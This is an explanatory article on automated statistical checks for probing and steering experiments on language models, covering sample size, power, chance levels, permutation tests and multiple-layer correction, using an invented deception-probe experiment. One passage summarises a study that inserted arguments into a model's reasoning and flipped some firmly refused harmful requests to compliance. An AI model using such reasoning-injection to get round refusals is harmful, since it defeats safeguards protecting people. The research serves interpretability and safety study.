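# Automated sanity checks for probing and steering experiments on language models

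## What probing and steering experiments measure, and what a check does

Probing and steering are two ways of studying what goes on inside a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a probing experiment, researchers train a small classifier to predict a property of a text, such as whether a reply is deceptive, from the numbers the model computes while processing that text. In a steering experiment, they change those numbers while the model runs and observe the effect on its output. Researchers use the two methods, often together, to argue that a model represents a concept internally and that the representation affects what the model does.

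Both kinds of experiment produce a number that can look good even when the researchers have found nothing. The sample may be too small to distinguish a real effect from luck. A probe for deception may detect only length, because the deceptive replies in the dataset happen to be longer, and a steering vector may raise a deception rating because it makes the text strange. Sanity checks are tests for such problems. An automated check is a program that runs such a test on an experiment's data, code or results and returns a pass, a warning or a failure.

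### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update in this form, leaving out a rescaling step:

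vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. The layers only add to this vector, so it is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation here is the value of that vector at one layer and one token position.

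A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces 3,200 activations for a reply of 100 tokens, or about 13 million numbers. The experimenter has to choose which activations to use. The last token is a common choice of position, because attention at that point can draw on the whole text. The layer has no such default, and most teams try many.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes on image classifiers to thermometers. A researcher places one at each layer and takes a reading, which must not disturb the model. Language researchers later adopted the method. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes it as one of the prominent ways to analyse language-processing networks, but warns that recent studies had exposed limitations.

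A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. For an activation x it computes the score

s = w · x + b

which means: multiply each entry of x by its weight, add up the products, then add b. A positive score counts as "deceptive", a negative one as "honest". Training searches for the w and b that make the average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)) small over the training examples, where y is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. This quantity, the logistic loss, is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it grows steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, fits its linear probes in this way, separately at each of six layers. The language model itself stays frozen, so that only the probe's weights change.

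A probe's score on its training examples is almost useless as evidence. A linear probe can almost always separate 160 points perfectly in a space of 4,096 dimensions, even if a coin toss decided their labels. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with enough features to fit random labels gives readings that are "entirely meaningless". Experimenters therefore hold some examples back from training and score the probe on those.

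The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples on the correct side of zero. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With three deceptive and two honest test replies, there are six such pairs; if the deceptive reply has the higher score in five of them, AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance is 0.5. A probe can have an AUROC of 1 but only 50% accuracy on a balanced test set if it ranks the replies perfectly but its constant b is so high that it labels them all deceptive. Some papers rescale AUROC. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), with negative values set to zero, so chance becomes 0 and an AUROC of 0.75 becomes 50. A program that compares a score with chance must therefore use the chance value for that score's scale.

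A good test score shows only that the activations contain information about the label and that a linear rule can extract it. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later layer. Finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

### Making and adding a steering vector

The standard recipe is a difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started from multiple-choice questions and wrote out each one twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour they were after and once with the opposite letter. They recorded the activation at the answer letter in both versions, subtracted one from the other, and averaged over all the pairs:

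v = average of (activation with the behaviour − activation without it)

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an earlier method, Activation Addition, that used a single pair of prompts. Averaging over hundreds of pairs cancels much of what is specific to any one question. If the data are not paired, the experimenter subtracts the mean activation of one class from the mean of the other.

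During generation, the experimenter replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with h + αv. The coefficient α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. Panickssery and colleagues did this at every token position after the prompt. They tested every layer and found the largest effect at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed. They limited the range of α because large coefficients damaged the text.

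Readers can learn little about the strength of steering from the coefficient alone, because activations differ in size between layers and models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports the size of the added vector relative to the typical size of the activations at that layer. For example, a vector of length 5 with a coefficient of 2 adds a vector of length 10, which is 20% of a typical activation of length 50 but only 5% of one of length 200. When a steering experiment shows no effect, the added vector may have been too small, and when it shows a large effect, the vector may have been large enough to make the model's text incoherent.

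Researchers also take directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has a strength, which researchers can score like a probe's output, and a direction, which they can add to the activations to steer the model.

A feature that works well for probing may not work well for steering. Tan and colleagues had ten AI agents search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best matched each of 20 concepts. At separating texts about the concept from other texts, the best agent scored 92.91 out of 100, close to the 98.92 for features picked by human experts. At steering the output towards the concept, the best agent score was 31.47, little more than half the experts' 57.75. Probing and steering results therefore need separate checks, even when they concern the same direction.

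### An invented experiment

The experiment below is invented. Nobody ran it, and its numbers serve only to give the checks something to work on.

A team collects 200 responses from a language model, half labelled deceptive and half honest. It uses 160 for training and 40 for testing, with equal numbers of each class in both sets. The activations have width 4,096, and the team trains one probe at each of the model's 32 layers. The best probe classifies 26 of the 40 test responses correctly (65%). The team then makes a steering vector at that probe's layer from the difference of means and adds it while the model answers 20 prompts. A second model scores each answer for deception from 1 to 5. The average score rises from 2.1 without the vector to 2.6 with it. The team concludes that the model represents deception and that the vector controls it.

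In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deceptive arguments. The probes' accuracy was at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% on models above 7 billion, and over 90% on versions of those larger models with reasoning training. An accuracy of 65% would not clearly show whether a probe had found anything, and checks are most useful for ambiguous results like that.

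### Null distributions, false alarms and misses

Judging the 65% score requires knowing what the same procedure would score if there were nothing to find. The usual way to find out is to remove the effect by shuffling the labels, so that "deceptive" and "honest" fall on responses at random. The team then trains and scores the probes exactly as before, and repeats the process many times with a new shuffle each time. The scores from these runs form a null distribution. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a score at least as high as the real one. If 12 of 999 shuffled runs match or beat the real score, the estimated p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The added 1s count the real run and keep the estimate above zero.

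A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, though people often misread it as the probability that the finding is false. Its meaning therefore depends on the null. Shuffling the labels breaks every link between them and the responses, including links through length or wording. A low p-value from shuffled labels makes luck an unlikely explanation, but a probe that has learned only the length of the reply will also get one if length is associated with the labels. Much of the work in designing a check is choosing which links the null should break and which it should keep.

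A check can be wrong in two ways. Suppose it passes any probe with a p-value below 0.05. About one in twenty probes that have found nothing will still pass. Each of these is a miss, a flawed experiment that the check let through. (A statistician testing for an effect would call this a false positive, but here the check is looking for the flaw.) A probe with a real but weak signal may also have a p-value of 0.1, in which case the check raises a false alarm about a sound experiment. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. No choice of threshold avoids this tradeoff, but more data makes it possible to reduce both kinds of error.

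### The parts of a check

An automated check has four parts. The input is the data the program needs, such as the test labels and the probe's scores. The comparison is between the result and a reference, such as a null distribution or a simpler classifier. The threshold is how large the difference has to be, and it should be set before anyone sees the result. The verdict is the output, chosen from a short list fixed in advance.

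The LessWrong post *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe* describes one example, a tool called SIEVE. SIEVE's first check compares the probe's AUROC on balanced, held-out data with chance and with baselines that use only statistics of the text. It requires at least 50 examples per class. To pass, the probe must beat chance by at least 0.03 and every text baseline by at least 0.02, measured at the cautious end of the confidence interval. The possible verdicts include "not decodable", "surface confounded" and "insufficient protocol", the last for experiments too incomplete for any other verdict. The thresholds are one developer's choices, not an agreed standard, but they are explicit, so a critic can dispute them. The invented experiment has only 20 test responses per class, so it fails the minimum before any comparison.

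A careful reviewer could do all this by hand, but the main reason to automate it is the volume of work to review. AI agents now design and run interpretability experiments and refine their hypotheses from the results, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes. In a conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce. In *The Story is Not the Science*, by Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), expert reviewers needed an average of 2.2 hours to review a single research output.

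For a probing and steering experiment like the invented one, the checks answer five questions, in this order:

1. Can the measurement show the effect at all, given 40 test responses and a five-point judge?
2. Does the score beat chance, given that the team tried 32 layers and reported the best?
3. Could surface features of the text, such as length or wording, explain the score?
4. Does the result depend on what the model learned, or would a network with random weights give much the same?
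5. Is the steering effect specific to this vector, or would another push of the same size do as well?

The order saves work, since there is little point in testing whether reply length explains a score that chance already explains. It also keeps a pass on a later check from making up for a failure on an earlier one. If a probe performs at chance, a steering effect that survives every control doesn't change that result, and any comparison is of little use if the measurement could not have detected a difference.

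## Is the measurement fine enough to show the effect?

A resolution trap is a conclusion drawn from a measurement too coarse to show the effect in question. A kitchen scale that reads in whole kilograms shows zero for a letter, but that doesn't mean the letter weighs nothing. In probing and steering experiments, a coarse measurement can also produce a large number by chance, which the team then reports as a finding.

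"Resolution trap" is a descriptive label, not an established term. The nearest defined quantity is the resolution ratio, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) defines as the number of test items in a comparison divided by the number it needs.

### Too few test items

Accuracy on n test items can move only in steps of 1/n. With 40 responses, one more correct answer adds 2.5 points, so no probe in the invented experiment could have scored 66%. Sampling noise matters more than the steps. A 95% confidence interval expresses that noise as a range, computed so that over repeated samples 95% of such ranges contain the true value. For an observed share p of n items, the Wilson interval has the ends

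(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a probe classifies 26 of 40 examples correctly, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 49.5% to 77.9%, so the probe could be at chance (50%) or fairly good. With 260 of 400 correct, the accuracy is still 65%, but the interval narrows to 60.2–69.5%.

Whether a probe's score is distinguishable from chance can depend on the formula used for the interval. For the same 26 out of 40, the textbook interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 50.2% to 79.8%, which just excludes chance. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which works well only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) simulated test sets with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. Even with 100 items, the 95% textbook intervals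 did so only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval remained reliable on small test sets. When a probe gets 40 out of 40 right, the textbook interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval still extends down to 91%.

AUROC can look more precise than it is. With 20 responses per class there are 400 pairs, so it moves in steps of 0.0025, much finer than the steps in accuracy. But a probe whose scores are unrelated to the labels will still have an AUROC between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of samples of that size.

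The sample size in these formulas is the number of independent items. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling noise) was three times as large when he accounted for the grouping. Similarly, a probing team that scores every token of 40 responses may have 4,000 scores, but it has at most 40 independent items. If the honest and deceptive replies come in pairs from the same prompts, the independent items are the prompts.

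This test is the easiest to automate. SciPy, a standard Python library, computes the Wilson interval in one line of code, and *evalci* (2026) describes a small library that computes intervals and significance tests from a table of per-item scores. The program needs the item scores and a column that names each item's group. It warns when the interval includes the chance level.

The number of items needed depends on the claim. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) measured how often three language models, used as explainers, rationalised an agent's wrong actions, and found rates between 80% and 95% with 20 cases per model. Twenty cases are enough to show that the rate is high, since the confidence interval for the lowest rate, 16 out of 20, starts at 58%. They are too few to rank the models, and the paper withdraws any such ranking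 and recommends at least 100 cases per model.

### Too little power

A confidence interval describes the noise after the fact. Power is the matching quantity for planning: the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The usual target is 80% power at the 5% significance level. To compare two separate groups of answers, such as steered and unsteered ones that a judge marks deceptive or not, a team needs roughly

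n per group ≈ 16·p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the typical rate and δ the difference to detect. The 16 comes from two facts. The difference between two rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), and the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors for 80% power (1.96 to pass the 5% threshold and 0.84 to do so four times in five). Twice 2.8² is about 16. A 5-point difference near 50% therefore takes about 1,600 answers per group, and a 10-point difference about 400.

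Testing a single probe against a fixed chance level takes fewer responses, about 2/δ² for accuracies near 50%. Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable effect for a test set of a given size. With 40 responses it is 22 percentage points, so the invented team could count on detecting a probe only if its true accuracy was at least about 72%.

With 40 responses, a team can miss a real effect or overstate its size. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 27 of the 40 to be correct. A probe with a true accuracy of 65% reaches that threshold only 44% of the time, and otherwise the team reports "no effect". A probe with a true accuracy of 60% reaches it 21% of the time, and the team then reports an accuracy of at least 67.5%, which is at least 7.5 percentage points too high.

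Steering experiments can do better by running the same prompts with and without the vector. The noise then comes only from the differences within each prompt, and Kotawala gives the required number as

N* = (2.8·σ/δ)²

with σ the standard deviation of those differences. Across 40 leaderboard comparisons between models, this formula needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the unpaired one. A program that calls a standard power calculator has to be careful, though. In Kotawala's example the right answer was 1,028 items, but three of five common formulas and tools led to 515 when the user applied the usual correction for pairing to their output.

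If the team uses the observed gap as δ, N/N* is the resolution ratio. For the invented probe, which scored 15 points above chance on 40 responses, the ratio is about 0.5. One of Kotawala's leaderboard pairs had a similar ratio on 10,042 items, and its p-value was 0.049 by one standard test and 0.054 by another. Kotawala acknowledges that the ratio adds no information to a p-value for a single comparison, but the team can use it to work out how much more data to collect.

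With few items, counting by hand shows the smallest detectable effect more clearly than a formula does. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of controllers meant to make AI agents more reliable, used 60 tasks per comparison. The test counts only tasks whose outcome changed. If five change and all five improve, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With six, it is 0.031, which is below the 0.05 threshold, so the smallest improvement that could pass was 6 tasks out of 60, or 10 percentage points. A controller that improved 5% of tasks would have changed three on average, and the test would have detected it 7.9% of the time. Detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks. Even a perfect controller could not have passed, because there were too few correctable errors to gain 10 points.

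When prompts are scarce, a team can sample several answers to each. In one of Miller's worked examples, going from one answer to ten on each of 198 questions reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Extra answers reduce the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from the choice of questions, so the gain levels off.

### Too few shuffles

A p-value from shuffled labels has a floor. With B shuffles, even a real score that beats every one of them gets

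smallest possible p = 1/(B + 1)

A team that runs 100 shuffles can't get a p-value below 0.0099. If its threshold is 0.0025, perhaps because it tests 20 concepts and divides 0.05 among them, it needs at least 399 shuffles. A program can compare the smallest possible p-value with the threshold before the experiment runs.

Running only the minimum number of shuffles is a poor plan, because a single unlucky shuffle then fails the probe. Suppose the true p-value is 0.001. With 399 shuffles and a threshold of 0.0025, the probe passes only if no shuffle matches or beats its score, which happens about 67% of the time. With 9,999 shuffles, the probe can pass even if 24 of them match or beat its score, so it almost always passes. Shuffling takes little compute for a linear probe, since the team has already stored the activations.

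A small dataset also limits how low the p-value can go, however many shuffles you run. With three examples in each class, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot go below 0.05.

### Coarse scales, ceilings and floors

The five-point judge in the invented experiment gives only whole numbers. Its average score rose by half a point, which is a total of 10 points over the 20 answers. Ten answers may have gone up by one point each, or three may have gone up by several points while the other 17 stayed the same. Rounding can also erase a change. If steering moves every answer from 2.1 to 2.4 on a finer scale, a judge that always rounds to the nearest whole number gives each answer a 2 both before and after steering.

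*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which examines automatic descriptions of SAE features, reports scores for five descriptions of one feature. On one metric, the scores ranged from −0.47 to 0.53. On another, called fuzzing, each description scored either 0.50 or 0.55, which is too coarse to rank all five. All the fuzzing and detection scores were multiples of 0.05, the step that 20 test items would give.

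A finer scale is often available without extra model runs. If the judge gives its rating as a single token, the experimenter can average the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. Miller recommends the same approach for multiple-choice answers, where in his example it removes two-thirds of the variance. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are) to get steadier scores. In a true-or-false example, setting it to zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1 and triples the smallest variance a team can reach.

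Scores at the ceiling or floor of a scale can also hide differences. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained a linear probe for sentiment on the small model Gemma 3 1B. It scored 1.000 on held-out examples at the input embedding, before any layer had run, and stayed there across almost all 26 layers. These scores can't show which layer represents sentiment best, because no layer can score above 1.000.

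*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a false "no effect" caused by a ceiling. The experiment placed text at the start of a model's reasoning to argue that a harmful request was acceptable, and checked whether the model would switch from refusing to complying. It switched on none of 7 requests, all of which it already refused firmly. Text arguing the opposite way readily turned harmless requests into refusals, so reasoning seemed able to push the model only towards refusal. But when the author used a graded series of arguments, the strongest switched 6 out of 10 firmly refused requests, and 5 out of 10 in a repeat. The original 0 out of 7 was weak evidence anyway, since its Wilson interval reaches 35%. These are small numbers from one research programme, and the note includes only the failures that the author caught,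 so it can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

A program tests for these problems by counting the distinct values the score takes and the baseline items that score at the top or bottom of the scale. It then compares the effect the team hopes to see with the room the score has to move. That room is the maximum score minus the baseline mean, or the baseline mean minus the minimum score if the vector should lower the score.

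### Sweeps that skip the effect

Teams with limited computing time often test only every fourth or eighth layer. Suppose an effect shows up in w neighbouring layers and the team tests every s-th layer. If s is no larger than w, at least one tested layer will show the effect. If s is larger, the team will miss the effect with probability 1 − w/s, assuming it is equally likely to lie anywhere. For an effect three layers wide and a step of eight, the probability of missing it is 5/8.

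A real effect can show up at only some layers. Reblitz-Richardson replaced activations from a harmful request with those from a harmless counterpart and measured how far an 8-billion-parameter Llama model moved away from refusing. The shift was −0.12 at layer 8, −0.11 at layer 12 and −0.20 at layer 14. At layer 16 it was only −0.014, apparently because the model had settled on its answer by then, so someone who tested only that layer would have reported no effect.

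The same layer also led to a false finding. The author compared how differently two models, Llama and OLMo, responded to adding harmful content and to removing it. At layer 16, the models differed by 1.03 on this measure, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. At layer 12, where both models still responded, they differed by 0.26.

The best layer to steer can also differ from the layer the SAE was trained on. AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* describes steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with features from an SAE trained on layer 50. Steering worked best at layer 33 and produced far less coherent responses at layer 50.

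Steering coefficients also have a useful range, from the smallest that changes the behaviour to the largest that leaves the text readable. A grid in which each value is r times the last is sure to include a value in that range if r is at most the range's upper end divided by its lower end. If the range is 2 to 6, the grid 0.1, 1, 10 has no values in it, while 1, 2, 4, 8 has two.

Nobody knows the width of the effect in advance, so an automatic test has to look for signs that the grid is too coarse, such as a best result at the edge of the grid, or a single layer or coefficient that gives a good result when its neighbours don't. The program can also run a few points halfway between the tested ones on a small sample, and fail the grid if one of them clearly beats both neighbours. Each added point is another chance to get a good result by luck, so the significance test has to count it.

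### Averages over tokens

Many teams average a response's activations over all its tokens before they train a probe. If the signal appears at k of T tokens and has size d there, its size in the average is k·d/T. The noise also shrinks, by a factor of √T if the tokens are independent. A signal of three standard deviations at one token in 100 then becomes 0.3 standard deviations in the average. In practice, neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so the noise shrinks less and the signal falls below 0.3 standard deviations.

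Steering metrics can also miss an effect when they average over a long answer. If a vector changes one decisive word, the average change can still be close to zero.

Measuring at a single token is not always better than averaging over several. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a model's refusal direction lay among its directions for moral content, measuring at the last token before the reply. As a positive control, a case where the answer is known to be yes, Reblitz-Richardson tested each of several moral directions against the rest. They scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 0.557. Because the measurement failed to detect known moral directions, it can't show that another direction is absent. The activations varied along only about 15 effective dimensions at that token, compared with 40 or more over the request. The positive control worked when the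 activations were averaged over the request.

A program can score each position as well as the average, and warn if any position scores far above the average. It should also run a positive control wherever the team intends to measure, and not accept a null result from any position where the control fails.

### Arithmetic precision

Most large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but few significant digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers near h is

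gap = 2^(⌊log₂|h|⌋ − 7)

which for numbers from 64 to 128 is 0.5. Adding 0.2 to 100 gives 100.2, the computer rounds it to the nearest available number, and the result is 100. Any addition smaller than half the gap disappears.

Rounding matters more where the activation's entries are large. A steering vector of length 10 spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions adds about 0.16 to each. That change is kept where the activation is near 1, because the gap between representable numbers there is below 0.01, but it is rounded away wherever the activation exceeds 64. Some models have a few entries that large. Rounding can also hide changes in the outputs. Near 20 the gap is 0.125, so if a token's score (its logit) should rise from 20 to 20.05, the recorded value stays at 20.

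A one-line test computes (h + αv) − h in the format the model uses and compares the result with αv. If the two differ noticeably in length or direction, the team did not apply the intervention it describes. Doing the addition in 32-bit precision doesn't help if the program then rounds the sum back to bfloat16, so the later layers need the higher precision too.

### Supporting a claim of no effect

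A p-value above 0.05 does not show that an effect is absent, and neither does a low resolution ratio, as Kotawala points out. A team that wants to claim "the vector does nothing" has to use equivalence testing to show that any effect is too small to matter.

The team first chooses a margin, the largest effect it would still call negligible. It then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out effects above the margin and the other to rule out effects below minus the margin. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between these two limits. The team must therefore show that the effect is negligible, so a small, noisy experiment fails instead of passing by default.

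To show with 80% power that a probe is within 5 points of chance, a team needs about 860 test items, even if the probe has learned nothing. With the 40 responses in the invented experiment, the 90% interval extends 13 points either way, so even a score of exactly 20 out of 40 could not show that the result is within less than 13 points of chance. The method's weakness is that a wide margin makes any null claim easy to prove, so the team should fix the margin before the run and explain why a smaller effect wouldn't matter.

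Even without a formal equivalence test, a paper can give its detection limit. Reblitz-Richardson writes "no coupling detectable above" 0.10 instead of claiming that two directions are unrelated, and also warns against calling two effects different because only one passes the detection limit. Using 11 pairs of requests, the author had concluded in this way that two effects differed in kind. With 23 pairs and a direct comparison, the effects differed only in degree.

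### The rule before a run starts

The team writes down δ, the smallest effect that would matter for its conclusion, and supplies a small pilot from which the program can estimate σ. The run may start only if all of these hold:

- 2.8·σ/√n, for a single score or a paired difference, is no larger than δ, with n counting independent items. For a planned null claim the requirement is 2.9·σ/√n, with the margin in place of δ.
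- The baseline leaves more than δ of room on the scale.
- 1/(B + 1) is well below the threshold for the p-value.
- The sweep includes points between the layers and coefficients of main interest.
- The positive control works at the layer and token position where the team will measure.
- The added vector survives rounding.

If a condition fails, the verdict should be about the measurement, not the hypothesis. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels this outcome "measurement invalid" to distinguish it from a finding that the effect is absent. In a pilot for that study, 28 out of 30 cases showed the predicted effect, but the count missed a required confidence bound. The researchers kept the threshold, counted the pilot as a failure, and ran a final experiment on fresh random seeds with a planned power of 0.965.

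Collecting more data does not fix every failed experiment. Reblitz-Richardson considered repeating a chaotic experiment with a larger sample, but first used saved per-item results to estimate how much that would help. No feasible sample size would have been enough, because the outcome was at its ceiling. The calculation took an afternoon and needed no new model runs.

This check would have stopped the invented experiment before it started. The team had 40 test responses, but it needed about 200 to detect a probe 10 points above chance, or about 400 if it divided the 5% significance threshold among its 32 layers. It also had 20 prompts but needed 32 to detect a half-point rise in the judge's score, assuming the change has a standard deviation of one point across prompts.

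## Does the probe beat chance?

Once the test set is large enough, the hypothetical team can compare the probe's score with chance. The team assumed chance was 50%, which is correct for one probe on balanced classes but too low for the best of 32 probes. Several other common designs also have different chance levels.

### Chance levels other than 50%

Suppose a test set has 80 honest replies and 20 deceptive ones. A program that always answers "honest" gets 80% right. A probe that correctly labels 76 of the honest replies and 6 of the deceptive ones has an accuracy of 82%, which sounds good until you compare it with 80%. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of the constant answer:

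balanced accuracy = average, over the classes, of the share of that class labelled correctly

This probe's balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on each class, is (95% + 30%)/2 = 62.5%. A probe that always gives the same answer scores 50%, or 1/K with K classes. Most of the noise comes from the smaller class, since each deceptive reply changes the score by 2.5 points and each honest one by about 0.6.

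A chance baseline of 50% can be far too high when there are many classes. A program that picks one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random is right 2.2% of the time, and one that always picks the most common tag does better. The baseline for plain accuracy should therefore be the share of examples in the largest class, which a program can compute from the labels.

AUROC has a chance level of 0.5 at any class balance. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use it for this reason. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be correct. In one of their two models, only 17% of the insertions led to a correct answer, so a probe that always predicted an incorrect answer would have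 been about 83% accurate. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common score, has a chance level equal to the share of positive examples, so it varies with class balance.

### Tests that score below chance

Teams with little data often use leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they train on all examples but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat this for every example. With 100 honest and 100 deceptive responses, leaving out a deceptive one gives a training set of 99 deceptive and 100 honest responses. A probe that has found no signal then leans towards predicting "honest", which is wrong. Leaving out an honest response has the reverse effect, so a classifier that always predicts the majority class of its training set would get all 200 wrong.

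Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested the method on random data. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, had an average AUROC of 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5. Two other kinds of classifier averaged 0.48. They also built a dummy classifier that ignores the inputs and outputs the negative of the average training label. It reaches a perfect AUROC of 1 on any dataset, which shows that the average training label reveals the held-out label.

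Leaving out more examples at a time weakens the bias, but the bias disappears only if every fold has exactly the same class balance. Austin and colleagues propose removing one random training example of the opposite class each time, so that the balance never changes. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Without the correction, a check can wrongly flag a probe with a real but weak signal. If the AUROC is far below 0.5, the program should check the folds first.

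### Why a perfect training score means nothing

A straight line can separate three points in a plane however you label them, unless they all lie on one line. But no line can separate the four corners of a square by label if opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners don't. In d dimensions, a hyperplane (the flat boundary that a linear probe uses) can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position, meaning no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on.

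The weights w and the constant b together contain d + 1 adjustable numbers. Requiring the score to be exactly +1 or −1 at each of n points gives n linear equations, which have a solution for every choice of labels as long as n is at most d + 1. At width 4,096, the limit is 4,097 points. The invented team has only 160 training examples, so its probes can reach 100% training accuracy even on shuffled labels. Above the limit, the share of possible labellings that a probe can fit perfectly falls gradually, and it is still half at 8,194 points.

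A strong penalty on large weights can prevent the perfect fit. Even without one, a probe trained on shuffled labels averages 50% on new examples, so overfitting can inflate the test score only if the training and test data overlap.

### A permutation test, step by step

For the invented experiment, a label-permutation test goes as follows.

1. List every step of the analysis that used the labels. Here these are the training of 32 probes and the choice of the best layer.
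2. Record the final score with the real labels, 26 out of 40.
3. Shuffle the labels among the 160 training responses and, separately, among the 40 test responses, so that both sets stay balanced. Leave the activations where they are.
4. Train 32 new probes on the shuffled labels, score them on the shuffled test labels, and keep the best score. All layers must get the same shuffle.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 9,999 best scores.
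6. Add 1 to the number of best scores that are at least 26, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

The label-shuffling test requires about 320,000 probe fits, which take under an hour at 10 milliseconds each. Fitting a penalised linear probe requires only the dot products between its 160 training examples, which the program can compute once per layer, so the width of the activations hardly affects the running time. With a single fixed split, the program can avoid refitting by keeping the trained probes and shuffling only the test-set labels. This doesn't work with cross-validation, which also uses every label for training.

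Mistakes usually come from leaving something out of step 1. Suppose that, before splitting the data, the team picks the 20 dimensions that correlate best with the labels across all 200 responses. Even if the activations were independent noise, the probe would get roughly 80% of the test responses right, because the selection has already used their labels. A permutation test that begins after the selection gives a tiny p-value. If each shuffle repeats the selection, the null scores are also near 80%, and the result is no longer significant.

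Researchers who classify brain recordings face the same problem. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia* describes a complete version of the test. The researchers repeated feature selection, tuning and the whole nested cross-validation for each of 1,000 shuffles. In nested cross-validation, inner rounds choose the settings and outer rounds give the score.

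### The best of 32 layers

If the team had picked one layer in advance, the probability of at least 26 correct answers out of 40 by coin flips would be 0.040. This is a one-sided p-value, since only high scores count in the probe's favour, and many papers would call it significant. But the team tried 32 layers. If the layers were independent, the probability that at least one useless probe gets 26 or more would be

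1 − (1 − 0.040)³² ≈ 0.73

The median best score of 32 such probes is 26 out of 40, exactly what the team found.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tries. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/32, or 0.0016, and the best layer would need 30 correct answers. That is too strict for layers of one model, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold similar vectors and their probes make many of the same mistakes. If all 32 probes always agreed, the best layer's p-value would stay at 0.04. It would be 0.08 if they behaved like two independent probes, and 0.28 if they behaved like eight.

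With the permuted maximum, the team doesn't need to know how many independent probes the 32 are equivalent to, which is unknown in advance. Because step 4 applies the same shuffle to every layer, the best scores in the null distribution already reflect how strongly the layers correlate. The team can also compare every other layer's score with the same distribution. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* tried ten feature-selection settings and kept the best accuracy from each of 10,000 shuffles. It then compared all ten real accuracies with those maxima to get a corrected p-value for each setting.

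The best-known warning about uncorrected tests also comes from brain imaging. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with randomly set weights. The researchers tested whether each layer's main directions of variation correlated with sentiment across 300 sentences from film reviews, and some correlations had p-values below 0.05. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests and do not expect these correlations to remain significant after correction.

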